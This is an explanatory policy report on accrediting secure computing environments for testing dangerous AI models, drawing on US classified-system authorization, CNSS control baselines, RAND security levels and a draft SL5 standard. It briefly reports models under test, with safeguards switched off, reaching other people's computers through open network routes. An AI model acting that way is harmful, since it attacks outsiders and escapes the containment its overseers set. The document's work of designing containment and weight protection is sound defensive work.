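# Accrediting secure computing environments for testing dangerous AI models: lessons from classified systems

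## What it means to authorize a computing system

An authorization to operate (ATO) is a senior official's written decision that a computer system may run and that the risk that remains despite its safeguards is acceptable. US government agencies need one before they put a system into service, whether or not it holds classified information. Older documents call the decision accreditation, and the Department of Defense's *DoDI 8500.01* (2014) notes that authorizing officials used to be called "accrediting authorities". Agencies reach the decision through the seven-step Risk Management Framework (RMF). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, describes it in full in *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018).

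AI companies and government test institutes also need computers for studying models that may be dangerous, and someone has to decide when those computers are safe enough.

### The research cluster and its two hazards

A lab's research cluster is a large set of servers with AI chips, joined by a fast network and shared by many teams. Its storage holds model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Scheduling software assigns chips to the jobs that researchers submit, often from a laptop. People may use the same cluster to train new models, fine-tune existing ones (train them a little further for some purpose), study their inner workings and test them for dangerous abilities. The evaluation environment consists of the computers, networks and tools used for those tests.

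Testing a dangerous model in such a place creates two hazards, one of which is theft of the weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Good testing often requires access to the weights, but every extra person with access creates another way for them to leak. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, researchers at Palisade Research and the University of Oxford, argue in an opinion piece that auditors who can only send a model questions do shallow and unreliable work, and that research on a model's internals is almost impossible without gradients, the calculations that show how a change in each weight would change the output.

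Volkov and colleagues cite two real leaks. In January 2024, a large model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Press reports suggested that Mistral had shared the full model with a few other companies and that an employee at one of them leaked it. Meta had planned to release its LLaMA model slowly to researchers and partners, but it appeared on the forum 4chan a week after the announcement. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that neither leak came from a safety audit, and the Mistral leak, if the reports are right, didn't require a break-in. These cases are therefore decent evidence that weights leak once a company shares them, but weak evidence about what a skilled intruder could do to a cluster.

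The other hazard is that the model under test acts on systems outside the test. Evaluators give a model a command line and software tools, sometimes with a practice target to attack, and they may switch off its safeguards to see what it can do. If the environment has a working route to the internet, the model can reach other people's computers, as several developers reported in 2026. Protecting the weights from theft does little to prevent this, because even closely guarded weights can be loaded onto a test machine with an open internet connection. Isolating the test network doesn't prevent theft either if hundreds of employees can copy the weights from the storage that supplies it.

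### Who asks, who assesses, who signs

Three roles matter most in an authorization. The system owner, who is the official responsible for buying, running and maintaining the system, asks for approval and assembles the evidence. A control assessor checks whether the system's controls (individual security requirements, such as logging or two-person approval) are in place and work. The authorizing official reads the results and decides whether to approve the system.

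Under the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), the authorizing official or a representative chooses the assessor and must ensure that the assessor is appropriately independent. Contractors may carry out the assessment, but only a government official may accept the risk, according to *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The Department of Defense also forbids authorizing officials to delegate the decision, requires them to have relevant expertise in the technology, and makes the duty part of their annual performance review. If the risk level is "High" or "Very High", the chief information officer of that part of the department must record agreement or disagreement before the official issues an authorization to operate (ATO).

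Under NIST's definition, the official who signs an authorization accepts risk not only to the organization's operations and assets but also to individuals, other organizations and the nation. This broad definition suits AI testing because a stolen model, or one that attacks someone else's server, does much of its harm to outsiders.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Cloud Authorization Process* (2025) describes what an official reviews before authorizing the use of a commercial cloud service. The official checks whether the tests covered everything that the authorization will cover, then reads the independent assessor's report, the list of unrepaired weaknesses and the monitoring data, and may order more tests. If the risk is acceptable, the official accepts responsibility for it and attaches whatever restrictions seem necessary. A system can therefore have a valid authorization to operate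 (ATO) and a long list of known flaws. The signature on the ATO shows that a named person knew about the flaws and still allowed the system to run.

An authorization decision must also specify which hardware, software, people and connections it covers. The line around them is called the authorization boundary. NIST gives organizations considerable freedom in drawing it, though everything inside should generally be under the same management. Drawing the boundary too broadly makes the review unmanageable, while drawing it too narrowly increases the number of systems that need separate reviews. Services outside the boundary, such as a company-wide login system, can still provide inherited controls, which the system's owner does not have to build again.

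The rule on mixed contents may matter most to a lab. If a system holds information at several levels of sensitivity, the whole system is assigned the highest of those levels. Storing the most dangerous weights on the general research cluster would therefore place every harmless experiment there under the strictest requirements, which is a strong reason to store those weights elsewhere.

An authorization covers a particular combination of people, procedures and technology used for a particular purpose. Carroll reports that program managers often wrongly assume that an approved product stays approved wherever it is used. By the same logic, approval to store weights on a cluster would not cover running a model there with hacking tools.

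### The seven steps and their documents

1. Prepare. The organization assigns the roles, decides how much risk it will tolerate and identifies what it has to protect. The authorizing official sets the boundary. The products are a risk strategy, a risk assessment and an entry for the system in a register.
2. Categorize. The owner describes the system and rates the harm that would follow if its information leaked, became corrupted or became unavailable. The rating goes into the security plan.
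3. Select. The owner takes a control baseline, a starting set of controls for systems of that sensitivity, and adjusts it to the case. The security plan now lists each control and how the owner intends to meet it, along with a strategy for monitoring.
4. Implement. Engineers and managers put the controls in place. They correct the security plan wherever the finished system departs from it.
5. Assess. The assessor tests the controls and writes an assessment report. The owner fixes some of the failures and enters the rest in a "plan of action and milestones", a list of open weaknesses with a remedy and a deadline for each.
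6. Authorize. The owner submits the security plan, the assessment report and the list of weaknesses. The official weighs the risk and issues a decision document with the terms, any restrictions and usually an end date.
7. Monitor. For as long as the system runs, its owner tracks changes, assessors retest controls, and the official keeps judging whether the risk is still acceptable. All three documents need updating as things change, and the owner plans for the system's eventual disposal.

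After the first step, NIST allows organizations to take the steps out of order, for instance when a team builds software in short cycles. The authorizing official is also involved long before signing the authorization. In the Department of Defense's version, that official or a representative approves the categorization, the security plan and the assessment plan. If a lab copied only the final signature, its executive would approve a finished file without having had any say over what the assessors examined.

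The categorization step fits the theft of model weights better than it fits a model under test breaking into someone else's server. Theft is a loss of confidentiality, and the owner can rate the harm, but a break-in may leave the lab's own information intact. The official, who must also consider other organizations, should catch that risk at step six, but only if someone has included it in the file.

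The Pentagon is changing its own version of this process. In September 2025 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now also calls itself, announced a five-phase Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct built around constant monitoring. *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*, an article in the trade outlet MeriTalk, described it as a replacement for the RMF. But the older instruction still appears in CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), a November overview from a Pentagon-sponsored information center. Carroll, writing in August 2026, still describes military approvals in terms of the RMF steps and maps the new phases onto them. To understand how approval works, the seven steps remain the right place to start.

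### What the official can decide

The Department of Defense distinguishes four outcomes: a full ATO, an ATO with conditions, an interim authorization to test, and a denial.

A full ATO lets the system operate for a set period. In the military that can be up to three years, according to Carroll, though an official who doubts that a program will have money for security next year may grant only one. An ATO with conditions adds limits on use. NIST's examples include keeping the number of users to a minimum, restricting the hours of operation, logging more activity and disabling functions that nobody needs yet. An ATO for a cluster could similarly allow evaluations only without an outside network connection until the lab has repaired a particular weakness.

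An interim authorization to test permits a trial of the computer system itself, in its real setting, before all the controls are ready. The name is misleading for people who come to it from AI, who may assume it covers testing models. Under the U.S. Army's *Amplifying Guidance for an Interim Authorization to Test* (2024), officials may grant one only when a test needs live data or the operational environment. The authorization ends when the testing ends, after 18 months at most, and nobody may use the system for real work during that time. In an evaluation environment, testing models is the real work, so a lab that followed the Army's logic would use the interim authorization to try out a new cluster with a harmless model, and would seek a full authorization before loading a dangerous one.

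A system that is denied authorization must stay off or, if it is already running, stop all activity. The Department of Defense lets an official downgrade or revoke an authorization at any time if the risk warrants it, and NIST lists failure to maintain effective monitoring as one possible ground for withdrawal. When an authorizing official leaves, the successor must review the file and sign again, so a current officeholder has always personally accepted the risk.

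Authorization to run a system does not include permission to connect it to other networks. Under the *DISN Connection Process Guide* (2016) from DISA, the agency that operates the Pentagon's networks, a separate office issues a separate formal statement approving a system to join the department's network. This seems like one of the more useful practices for AI testing to copy, because a misbehaving model can affect others through an outside connection.

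An organization can issue an "authorization to use" for a system that another has already authorized, after reading the original file and accepting the risk to its own information. A test institute working on a company's cluster would be in roughly this position. NIST also provides for identical copies of a system at several sites. The developer's official approves one common file, and an official at each site accepts the risk of running the system there. This would roughly suit a company with several identical clusters.

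### Accrediting a room and authorizing a system

People still use the word accreditation for secure facilities, which makes it easy to confuse approving a room with approving a computer. A facility for classified work, often called a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), protects against people carrying information out. Volkov and colleagues write that visitors typically hand over their phones, the walls block sound and electromagnetic signals, staff search for devices left behind, and armed guards watch the entrance. They propose such rooms for AI audits because an auditor inside could have full access to a model but would find it hard to take anything away.

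A server in an accredited facility may still have weak passwords, missing logs or a badly configured network link, so it needs its own authorization. The facility does make that authorization easier to get. NIST describes a "facility authorization", in which an official approves a site's shared protections, such as entry controls and staff screening, and every system inside can inherit them. The site's rating then limits which systems it may house, so a building approved for moderately sensitive systems may be unsuitable for highly sensitive ones. Physical barriers mainly protect against theft by people on the premises, and they do not stop a model from reaching the internet through a cable somebody was allowed to install.

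### What a private lab is free to borrow

A private AI lab has no duty to follow this process unless it handles government information or runs a system on the government's behalf. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act, the law behind the RMF, makes the head of each agency responsible for the agency's information and for systems that the agency or its contractors operate. This includes a test institute inside a US agency. NIST states at the front of its guide that everyone else may use the framework voluntarily, so other private labs can choose which parts to adopt.

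The authorizing official's signature is the hardest part of the process to carry over to a private lab. Carroll notes that the military deliberately keeps authority over cybersecurity separate from authority over buying and building systems, so that security does not give way to cost and schedule. A company can appoint its own authorizing official, but that person will work for the business that wants the model tested and released. The military's separation is incomplete, because the Department of Defense prefers authorizing officials from the offices that need the system, on the view that they should weigh the mission against the risk. But those officials still answer to a chief information officer under a federal statute, and no one in a private lab has that obligation.

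Other parts transfer more readily, and how far they are worth transferring depends on four things. A lab needs a baseline, and governments did not write their sets of controls for classified systems with model weights in mind. It needs monitoring that detects when a control stops working, on machines whose software may change every day. It needs some idea of how much the controls would hinder research, a problem openly acknowledged in the early proposals. Volkov and colleagues wondered whether working in a secure room would cut an auditor's productivity by 20 percent or by a factor of ten, and left the question to future work. And since no lab can move everything into a hardened environment at once, it has to choose the order in which to move storage, probing, fine-tuning and the testing of dangerous abilities.

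## What the rules for classified systems require

US agencies draw control baselines from a catalog, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53. It contains more than 1,000 controls in 20 families, such as access control, physical protection and supply chain risk. No system needs all of them, and a companion publication, SP 800-53B, sets out the baselines.

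Every control has a code, such as AC-2 for the management of user accounts. A number in parentheses marks an enhancement, which is an extra requirement that strengthens the parent control. AC-2(13), for example, requires administrators to disable the accounts of people who pose a high risk. The catalog leaves the deadline and many other details blank, and the organization adopting the control fills them in. Two organizations can therefore both claim to meet AC-2(13) even if one allows thirty minutes to disable an account and the other allows a week.

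The fifth revision is still current, with amendments. In August 2025, NIST (2025) issued Release 5.2.0, which mainly concerns the security of software updates and patches. The release added three entries to the catalog but did not change the baselines, so the new entries apply to an agency only if it chooses them.

### One rating or three

The owner of an ordinary federal system rates how much harm would result if information leaked (loss of confidentiality), if someone altered it (loss of integrity), or if people could not use it when they needed it (loss of availability). Each rating is low for limited harm, moderate for serious harm, or high for severe or catastrophic harm. The owner then applies the baseline for the highest of the three ratings, called the high-water mark, to the whole system.

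National security systems, which agencies use for intelligence, military command and weapons or to hold classified information, follow a different rule. NIST's standards bind them only if the officials in charge of such systems agree. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body, sets their requirements in CNSSI 1253, *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022). The instruction has the system's owner keep the three ratings separate and write them as a string, such as M-M-H, so there are 27 possible categorizations instead of three.

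Some clusters hold contents that must never leak but could be out of service for a week without much harm. The ordinary federal rule rates such a system high overall, so its owner starts with a requirement for a second processing site and emergency power. CNSS puts those two requirements in the baseline only when the availability rating is moderate or high, so they don't apply to a cluster like this, whose availability rating is low. Separate ratings fit AI research well, since secrecy often matters far more there than uptime. They don't remove the problem with mixed contents, however, because CNSS still takes the highest rating within each kind of harm, and one dangerous set of weights raises the confidentiality rating of the entire system.

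CNSS built its baselines by adding to NIST's. It assumed that an organization has disloyal insiders, that skilled and persistent attackers are targeting its systems and may already be inside, and that good practice goes beyond NIST's minimum. It gives a short reason for each addition. For example, control AC-2(13) requires an organization to disable a user's account within a set time of discovering that the user poses a significant risk. NIST requires this only for systems rated moderate or high. CNSS extends it to low-rated systems, citing insider threat, and sets the limit at 30 minutes. A lab that expects foreign intelligence services to want its weights has good reason to make the same assumptions, which is the main argument for starting from the CNSS tables instead of NIST's.

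The Department of Defense (DoD) requires its organizations to use the CNSS controls on all their systems, not only national security systems. Its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) cites an October 2023 memorandum for this requirement.

A lab that copied only the CNSS baselines would miss some of the rules for classified information. The baselines leave out requirements specific to classified data, to information with special legal protection, and to links between networks of different classification. Agencies cover these with overlays, which are published additions and changes to a baseline. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a civilian agency, includes a "Classified Systems Overlay" alongside CNSSI 1253 in its *Authorizing Official Program Guidance Documents*.

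It might not be able to read every layer either. CSIAC's *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart* lists an intelligence overlay, approved in November 2023, that only people with a government access card can download. The changelog shows no replacement for CNSSI 1253 itself between January 2024 and August 2026, so the 2022 edition appears to still be in force.

### Clouds, intelligence systems and secure rooms

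Impact Level 6, ICD 503 and ICD 705 often come up when people discuss protecting AI models to a classified standard, but none of them replaces a control baseline.

Impact Level 6 is the top level on the DoD's scale for commercial cloud services, and a service at that level may hold information classified up to Secret. The name has little to do with the low, moderate and high impact ratings described above. Impact Level 6 matters to labs because many of them rent their computing power, and it is an established way for a private data center to handle classified work. The rating covers only the provider's service, so a customer still needs an authorization for whatever it builds on top.

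Intelligence Community Directive 503 (ICD 503) sets the approval process for intelligence agencies' computer systems. It makes each agency's leadership responsible for managing the risk and encourages agencies to accept one another's assessments. The DoD's AI guide refers people to the intelligence community's policies if they use AI with sensitive compartmented information, a category of intelligence with extra access restrictions.

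ICD 705 allows agencies to store, use and discuss sensitive compartmented information only in an accredited facility, called a SCIF, whose construction must meet detailed specifications for things like walls, doors and alarms. A private firm can build to the same specifications without accreditation, and this may be worth doing to prevent visitors or staff from stealing model weights.

### Classified systems on company premises

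The closest precedent for a private lab is the authorization process that US defense contractors have gone through for years. A contractor buys the computers, keeps them in its own building and employs the people who run them. It may not process classified information on them until the government has assessed and authorized the system. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) acts as the authorizing official and is responsible for about 6,000 such systems, according to its *NISP Cybersecurity Office (NCSO)*.

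The contractor's security manager assembles the evidence and submits it through a government database called eMASS. A DCSA security professional, one of a staff spread over 26 field locations, works with the company throughout the system's life and reviews incidents, such as classified files turning up on an unclassified machine. If the contractor's system has to connect to another agency's classified network, DCSA can sign a separate agreement with that agency. DCSA staff also review the computer security measures of firms that must limit foreign owners' influence, which might include AI companies with foreign investors.

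The controls come from CNSSI 1253, and the process is the Risk Management Framework (RMF). The legal basis is a federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, which replaced an older DoD manual in February 2021. The working instructions are newer and come from the DCSA Assessment and Authorization Guide, which succeeded a 2020 DCSA process manual based on the fourth revision of SP 800-53. Contractors download the guide from eMASS. Others can request a copy by email, as should any lab that wants to follow this model.

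Contractors have complained about the new guide. At the March 2026 meeting of a joint government and industry advisory committee, a speaker reported progress in settling these complaints but insisted that regional offices must apply the document as a guide and not as a new set of requirements (minutes in NISPPAC, 2026). A private lab could easily have the same problem. If assessors at two sites read one document differently, researchers will move their work to the more lenient site.

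Contractors make mistakes even under government enforcement. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reports in *Industrial Security* (2026) that DCSA carried out over 4,600 security reviews in fiscal year 2025 and documented over 800 security violations and over 1,000 open vulnerabilities associated with contractors. These figures cover contractor security in general, including paper files and buildings, so they don't show how often authorized computers fail, but they suggest that a lab should plan for violations even under strict rules.

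The contractor model is attractive because the company operates the system, but someone outside the company decides whether it may run. No AI company has to accept that arrangement for its own weights. A company could partly replicate it by giving an outside assessor the right to withhold approval, although the company could always end the contract.

### What the controls would mean on a cluster

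The following table gives examples of the controls a research cluster would have to meet, one from each of eight families in the catalog. The third column lists the CNSS ratings for which the baseline includes each control.

| Family | Control | When CNSS requires it | On a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | AC-6, least privilege | Any confidentiality or integrity rating | A researcher who only sends questions to a model cannot read its weight files. |
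| Audit | AU-9(5), dual authorization | High integrity | Two people must approve before anyone moves or deletes the logs. |
| Configuration | CM-7(5), authorized software only | Any confidentiality or integrity rating | Servers run only the programs on an approved list. |
| Physical | PE-3(1), access to the system | Any confidentiality or integrity rating | The server room has its own lock and access list, in addition to the building's. |
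| Personnel | PS-4, termination | Any rating | A dismissed employee loses access the same day. |
| Communications | SC-7(9), threatening outgoing traffic | Any integrity rating | The network blocks attacks on outside computers and identifies the account responsible. |
| Integrity | SI-7(9), verified startup | Any integrity rating | Each server checks its startup software for tampering before it runs jobs. |
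| Supply chain | SR-11(2), service and repair | Any rating | Staff track a faulty AI chip while it awaits repair and before it returns to service. |

SC-7(9) addresses the danger that a model under test attacks other people's computers. Rating a system by the harm to its own information may miss this danger, but the baseline includes the control at every integrity level anyway. The control was written for human users, so a lab would need to give each test run its own account to trace traffic back to a particular model. It also depends on recognizing an attack, so SC-7(5), which blocks every connection not specifically allowed, is safer for an evaluation environment. CNSS requires SC-7(5) at every confidentiality and integrity level.

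Five entries in the CNSS tables have "dual authorization" in their titles, meaning that two people must approve an action. They cover access in general, logs, configuration changes, deleting backups and wiping storage media. Only the one for logs is in any baseline, so by default a system with the highest ratings requires two people to delete a log entry but only one to copy its most sensitive file. Agencies rely on clearances and the threat of prosecution to deter that person. A private lab has much weaker versions of both, so it needs the two-person rule for access, AC-3(2), more than an agency does, and has to add it to the baseline itself.

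CM-7(5) would probably annoy researchers most, because they install new software constantly and would have to wait for it to be added to an approved list. The control exists partly because attackers often get in through outside code, and CNSS cites both insiders and persistent attackers as reasons to apply it even to low-rated systems. One workable arrangement is to let researchers install what they like on machines that never hold protected weights, then send a fixed, reviewed package of software to the machines that do.

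SC-4 requires that information left in a shared resource, such as memory, not reach the next user, and CNSS applies this requirement at every confidentiality level. On a cluster, this means clearing the AI chips' memory between jobs, because fragments of a protected model could otherwise remain there for the next user.

### Tailoring and inheritance

A baseline is written for a typical system, and most systems differ from it in some way. CNSS follows NIST in assuming, among other things, that a system serves many users, has a general purpose and is connected to a network. An offline test cluster does not meet the last assumption, so CNSS's rules require its owner to tailor the baseline, which means adjusting it to suit the cluster.

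The owner tailors the controls in a set order, starting with any overlay that fits. CNSS describes overlays as bulk tailoring agreed by experts, and they save each owner from working out the same changes alone. The draft SL5 standard for AI data centers is an overlay. If two overlays conflict, the authorizing official settles the matter together with the owners of the system and its information. Next, the owner identifies controls that another part of the organization already supplies, removes those that do not apply, finds substitutes for those that the system cannot support, sets any values the controls leave open, and adds any controls that the risk assessment shows are missing.

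A system's owner may drop a control if the risk it addresses does not exist on that system, but not because the control is expensive or difficult. If the owner can't implement a control and has no substitute, it stays in the plan as an open weakness, with the risk written down for the official to see. Managers may not change the system's ratings to get a lighter or heavier baseline. They have to rate the system honestly and then argue about individual controls. These rules would be easy to copy, and they would stop a team from lowering its model's sensitivity rating to meet a deadline.

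Projects that inherit controls from a shared platform avoid far more work than they would by dropping controls. Assessors examine these "common controls", as CNSS calls them, only once, and each project's plan refers to the result.

Suppose, for illustration, that ten projects each need 400 controls. If each project has its own cluster, the ten teams must implement 4,000 controls in total and have them assessed. If a shared platform supplies 300 of the 400, the platform team handles those 300 once and each project team handles the other 100, which reduces the total to 1,300. Each additional project then adds 100 controls instead of 400. In practice the reduction is smaller because many controls are only partly shared. For example, the platform may collect logs, but the project team still has to decide which events are cause for concern.

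The DoD's AI guide applies the idea to models, which can in some cases inherit controls from the infrastructure they run on. The guide adds the condition that the model's developers should be able to see the weaknesses found in that infrastructure. Otherwise they may rely on a protection that the platform's assessor has marked as broken. Inheritance also means that a flaw in the shared login system affects all ten projects.

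### A worked example

Suppose an AI company wants to measure how much a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. It has produced a version without safeguards, which answers requests for such help. The company plans to test it on a small cluster in a locked room, with no connection to the internet or the office network. The ratings below are one defensible set of choices for this case.

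The owner starts by listing the kinds of information on the system and rating each one.

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the model without safeguards | High | High | Low |
| Dangerous test questions and the model's answers | High | Moderate | Low |
| Scores and logs | Moderate | High | Low |
| **Whole system** | **High** | **High** | **Low** |

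The confidentiality rating is high because a thief would get a capable model with no safeguards to remove, and the company could never recall it. A moderate rating would be enough if anyone could already download an equally capable model without safeguards, because the theft would then add little harm.

The integrity rating is more debatable. It is high here because the company will use the scores to decide whether to release the model. If someone alters the scores, or swaps the weights so that the evaluators test a weaker model, the company may release a dangerous model to millions of people. A company that repeats every important test on separate equipment could reasonably argue for a moderate rating.

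Low is the natural rating for availability because an outage delays the test, and the company can postpone the release until the test is done. If managers would release on schedule even without the result, the problem is the release policy, which availability controls such as backup generators would not fix.

CNSS lets the owner of each kind of information set its rating. That owner may work outside the operator's organization, so the operator may not control every rating. If a government test institute ran this cluster, the AI company would rate its model weights and the institute would rate its secret test questions.

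The system comes out as H-H-L. The owner looks up the controls for those ratings in the CNSS tables and starts tailoring. The most important additions are these:

- AC-3(2), dual authorization. Two people must approve every copy of the weights.
- AC-4(7), one-way flow. Weights and test tools enter through hardware that physically cannot carry data back out.
- AC-4(9), human review. Scores and selected answers leave by a separate route, and a person reads them first.
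- AU-5(4), shutdown on failure. If logging stops, the test stops.

None of the four is in any CNSS baseline. Even at low availability, the baseline does require an alert to staff in near real time when logging fails (AU-5). Without the automatic shutdown, however, a dangerous model could keep running unrecorded until someone acted on the alert. SC-7(10), which requires measures against smuggling data out, does not need to be added because the baseline includes it at every confidentiality level.

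The owner can also drop some controls, and the plan gives the reason for each. The cluster has no email, so it doesn't need spam protection (SI-8). It publishes nothing, so the owner can drop the rules for public web content (AC-22), along with a rule for laptops that connect remotely (SC-7(7)). The owner should keep the limits on outgoing traffic even though the cluster is supposed to be offline, because its configuration could be wrong.

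The patching rule is harder to apply to an offline system, because CNSS gives owners 30 days to fix software flaws and someone must carry in every update. Owners may not remove the control just because it is inconvenient. If the staff cannot meet the deadline, the owner might propose a substitute, such as erasing the servers after each test and rebuilding them from a checked copy. The authorizing official decides whether the substitute is good enough.

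The cluster can inherit most of the remaining controls. The building supplies guards, visitor records and fire protection, and the company supplies staff screening, security training and an incident response plan. The cluster needs its own accounts, however, and should not use the company's login system. Sharing that system would save effort, but it would require a live connection to the office network and give the system's administrators a way into the cluster.

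The ratings should not be permanent. The DoD's AI guide recommends checking, at least at every reauthorization, whether a system's outputs call for new ratings. That may not be often enough for this cluster. If researchers fine-tune the model to see how dangerous it can become, they create new weights that may be more harmful than the ones they loaded, so it makes sense to review the ratings before each such experiment.

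### What a private firm cannot copy

Some of the protection around classified systems comes from state power rather than from the controls. Security clearances are the first example, because government investigators can search police, financial and intelligence records that no employer can obtain. People with clearances must also keep reporting such things as foreign travel and contacts. DCSA lists this reporting among the things contractors must deal with under the current regulation, along with a certificate on foreign interests and a signed security agreement.

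A lab's best substitute for clearances is to combine its own background checks with controls that stop any single employee from taking the weights. As far as employment and privacy law allows, it can check the few people who handle weights, repeat the checks every few years, and write reporting duties into their contracts. It should add the controls because its checks will catch less than a government investigation. The two-person rule and strict limits on access provide much of the protection that a clearance would otherwise be expected to provide.

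The citizenship checks that CNSS requires at every confidentiality level should probably be left out, because US law generally forbids private employers to select staff by citizenship unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. CNSS accepts legal considerations as grounds for deciding that a control does not apply. The requirement for federal identity cards also has to be dropped, but the company can issue its own physical security keys instead.

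A firm also lacks the legal power to classify information. When an official classifies a document, everyone with authorized access to it has legal duties, whichever agency or contractor they work for. A company can instead mark its weights with an internal label, state which systems may hold material with that label and who may approve a transfer, and put the same terms in its contracts with cloud providers, auditors and test institutes. This works reasonably well for organizations that have signed, but it places no duty on a stranger who finds the weights online. That is a serious weakness because a leaked model can spread within hours.

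Criminal penalties also back the rules for classified systems. A person entrusted with national defense information can go to prison for losing it through gross negligence. For a private model, the nearest equivalent is the Economic Espionage Act, which makes stealing trade secrets a federal crime, with up to 15 years in prison if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government. That law covers only deliberate theft, so an engineer who carelessly leaves model weights on an unprotected server may be fired and sued but has probably committed no crime.

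A company can rely on trade secret law only if it has taken reasonable measures to keep the weights secret. Its security plan, access lists and logs would be the natural evidence of those measures, so a lab has a legal reason to keep authorization paperwork even though no government asks for it. The penalties available for carelessness are contractual: loss of access, dismissal and perhaps forfeited pay. They work best when a technical control already makes the careless act difficult.

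## What draft standards for AI computing add

A lab that starts from the government baselines has to tailor them considerably. Since 2024, several groups have tried to do that tailoring once so that each lab does not have to repeat it.

### RAND's five levels

Most of the vocabulary comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at a model's weights. These range from guessing a password to bribery, tampering by a supplier, and a military takeover of the building.

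RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined five security levels to match. A system meets Security Level 3 (SL3), for example, if it can probably stop the third class of attacker. The table gives the upper limit of each class's resources. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, reprints these limits from the original.

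| Level | Attackers | Resources, at most about | Example of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Login with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
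| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state groups | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Weights sit on a completely isolated network |

For each level, RAND also wrote a benchmark listing the minimum measures a system would need. The benchmarks draw on existing government rules. SL3 includes NIST's requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information, and SL4 includes FedRAMP High, the strictest federal standard for ordinary cloud services. Only SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that of Top Secret and compartmented intelligence. By these benchmarks, a lab that worries mainly about criminals and its own employees does not need a cluster secured to the standard of a classified system.

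The benchmarks rest on the judgment of experts, who scored each attack's feasibility for each class of attacker from 1 to 5. RAND generally placed a countermeasure at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A lab that has implemented everything on the SL4 list has therefore shown a lot of effort, but it has much weaker grounds for claiming that it would stop an intelligence agency. RAND warns against treating the benchmarks as a compliance regime.

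### Where the labs stand

People often confuse a lab's written commitments with outside estimates of what labs have done.

AI companies make security commitments in policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both first published in 2023. If a model reaches a certain level of capability or risk, the company commits to matching safeguards, and it often defines the security safeguards by the kind of attacker they should withstand. RAND found in 2024 that such policies did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures, and offered its security levels as a rough blueprint. A company that promises to withstand a certain attacker still decides which measures are enough and, unless an outsider checks, whether it has kept its promise.

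The outside estimates are vague about everything below the top of the scale. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community. Many of its experts believed that organizations already had many of the lower-level measures in place. The SL5 Task Force also says, in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that current best practice at leading AI companies falls short of SL5, and that on the default path companies will probably automate AI research before they reach it. The task force exists to promote SL5 and offers no measurements for this estimate, but security staff from the labs take part in its work, so it is probably well informed. Neither organization rates individual labs, so finding out whether a particular company is at SL2 or SL4 would require an inspection.

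### An overlay for the top level

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account so far of what SL5 would require. Version 0.1 was published in March for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that draws on about 100 engineers and specialists from AI labs, government and data center firms. The task force wants labs to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and of activating it within six months of choosing to. The contributors include the security chief of OpenAI and a deputy security chief of Anthropic, but according to the acknowledgments, being listed does not imply endorsement, and neither company took on an obligation by helping.

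The draft assumes the attacker in the bottom row of the table, with 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. Its main use case is a lab close to automating AI research, when a model becomes more valuable for internal work than for sale. The protected assets are "covered models", the research and software behind them, and their inputs and outputs. The lab decides which models are covered. This is a weak point because a lab under pressure could keep a dangerous model off the list, and the draft has no equivalent of the CNSS rule that forbids changing a system's rating to get a lighter baseline.

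The SL5 Task Force's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a partial overlay on NIST's control catalog. Each entry reprints a NIST control, and most then fill in its blanks or add guidance for AI. The online edition, updated June 4, is still version 0.1 and has 43 controls in ten families. Ten of the controls do little more than refer labs to NIST's existing advice on supply chains, so a fairly small number of entries contain the new material.

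The 43 controls in version 0.1 cover only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. None come from the catalog's families on logging, incident response, or assessment and authorization, so a lab that adopted only these controls would have a shielded building but no general rule about what its computers must log. Thiergart and colleagues intend the complete version to build on Impact Level 6 and its baselines, which would supply the missing controls.

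### Inside and outside the enclave

The draft places all SL5 work on a network with no connection to any outside network. The network may span several buildings or cities. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

The weight enclaves are isolated zones within that network for systems that need direct access to protected weights. Training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internals all happen there. Each enclave must fit inside one facility, and no network may directly connect two enclaves. Less risky models and most other research stay outside the enclaves but still behind the air gap.

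Suppose a researcher wants to see how a protected model represents a dangerous topic. The researcher writes the analysis code outside the enclave. After the code is tested, the lab signs it cryptographically, and chips in the enclave run only signed code. The results come out over a deliberately slow link. The draft bans interactive coding inside the enclave, so every revision must be tested and signed before it runs, which could slow exploratory work considerably.

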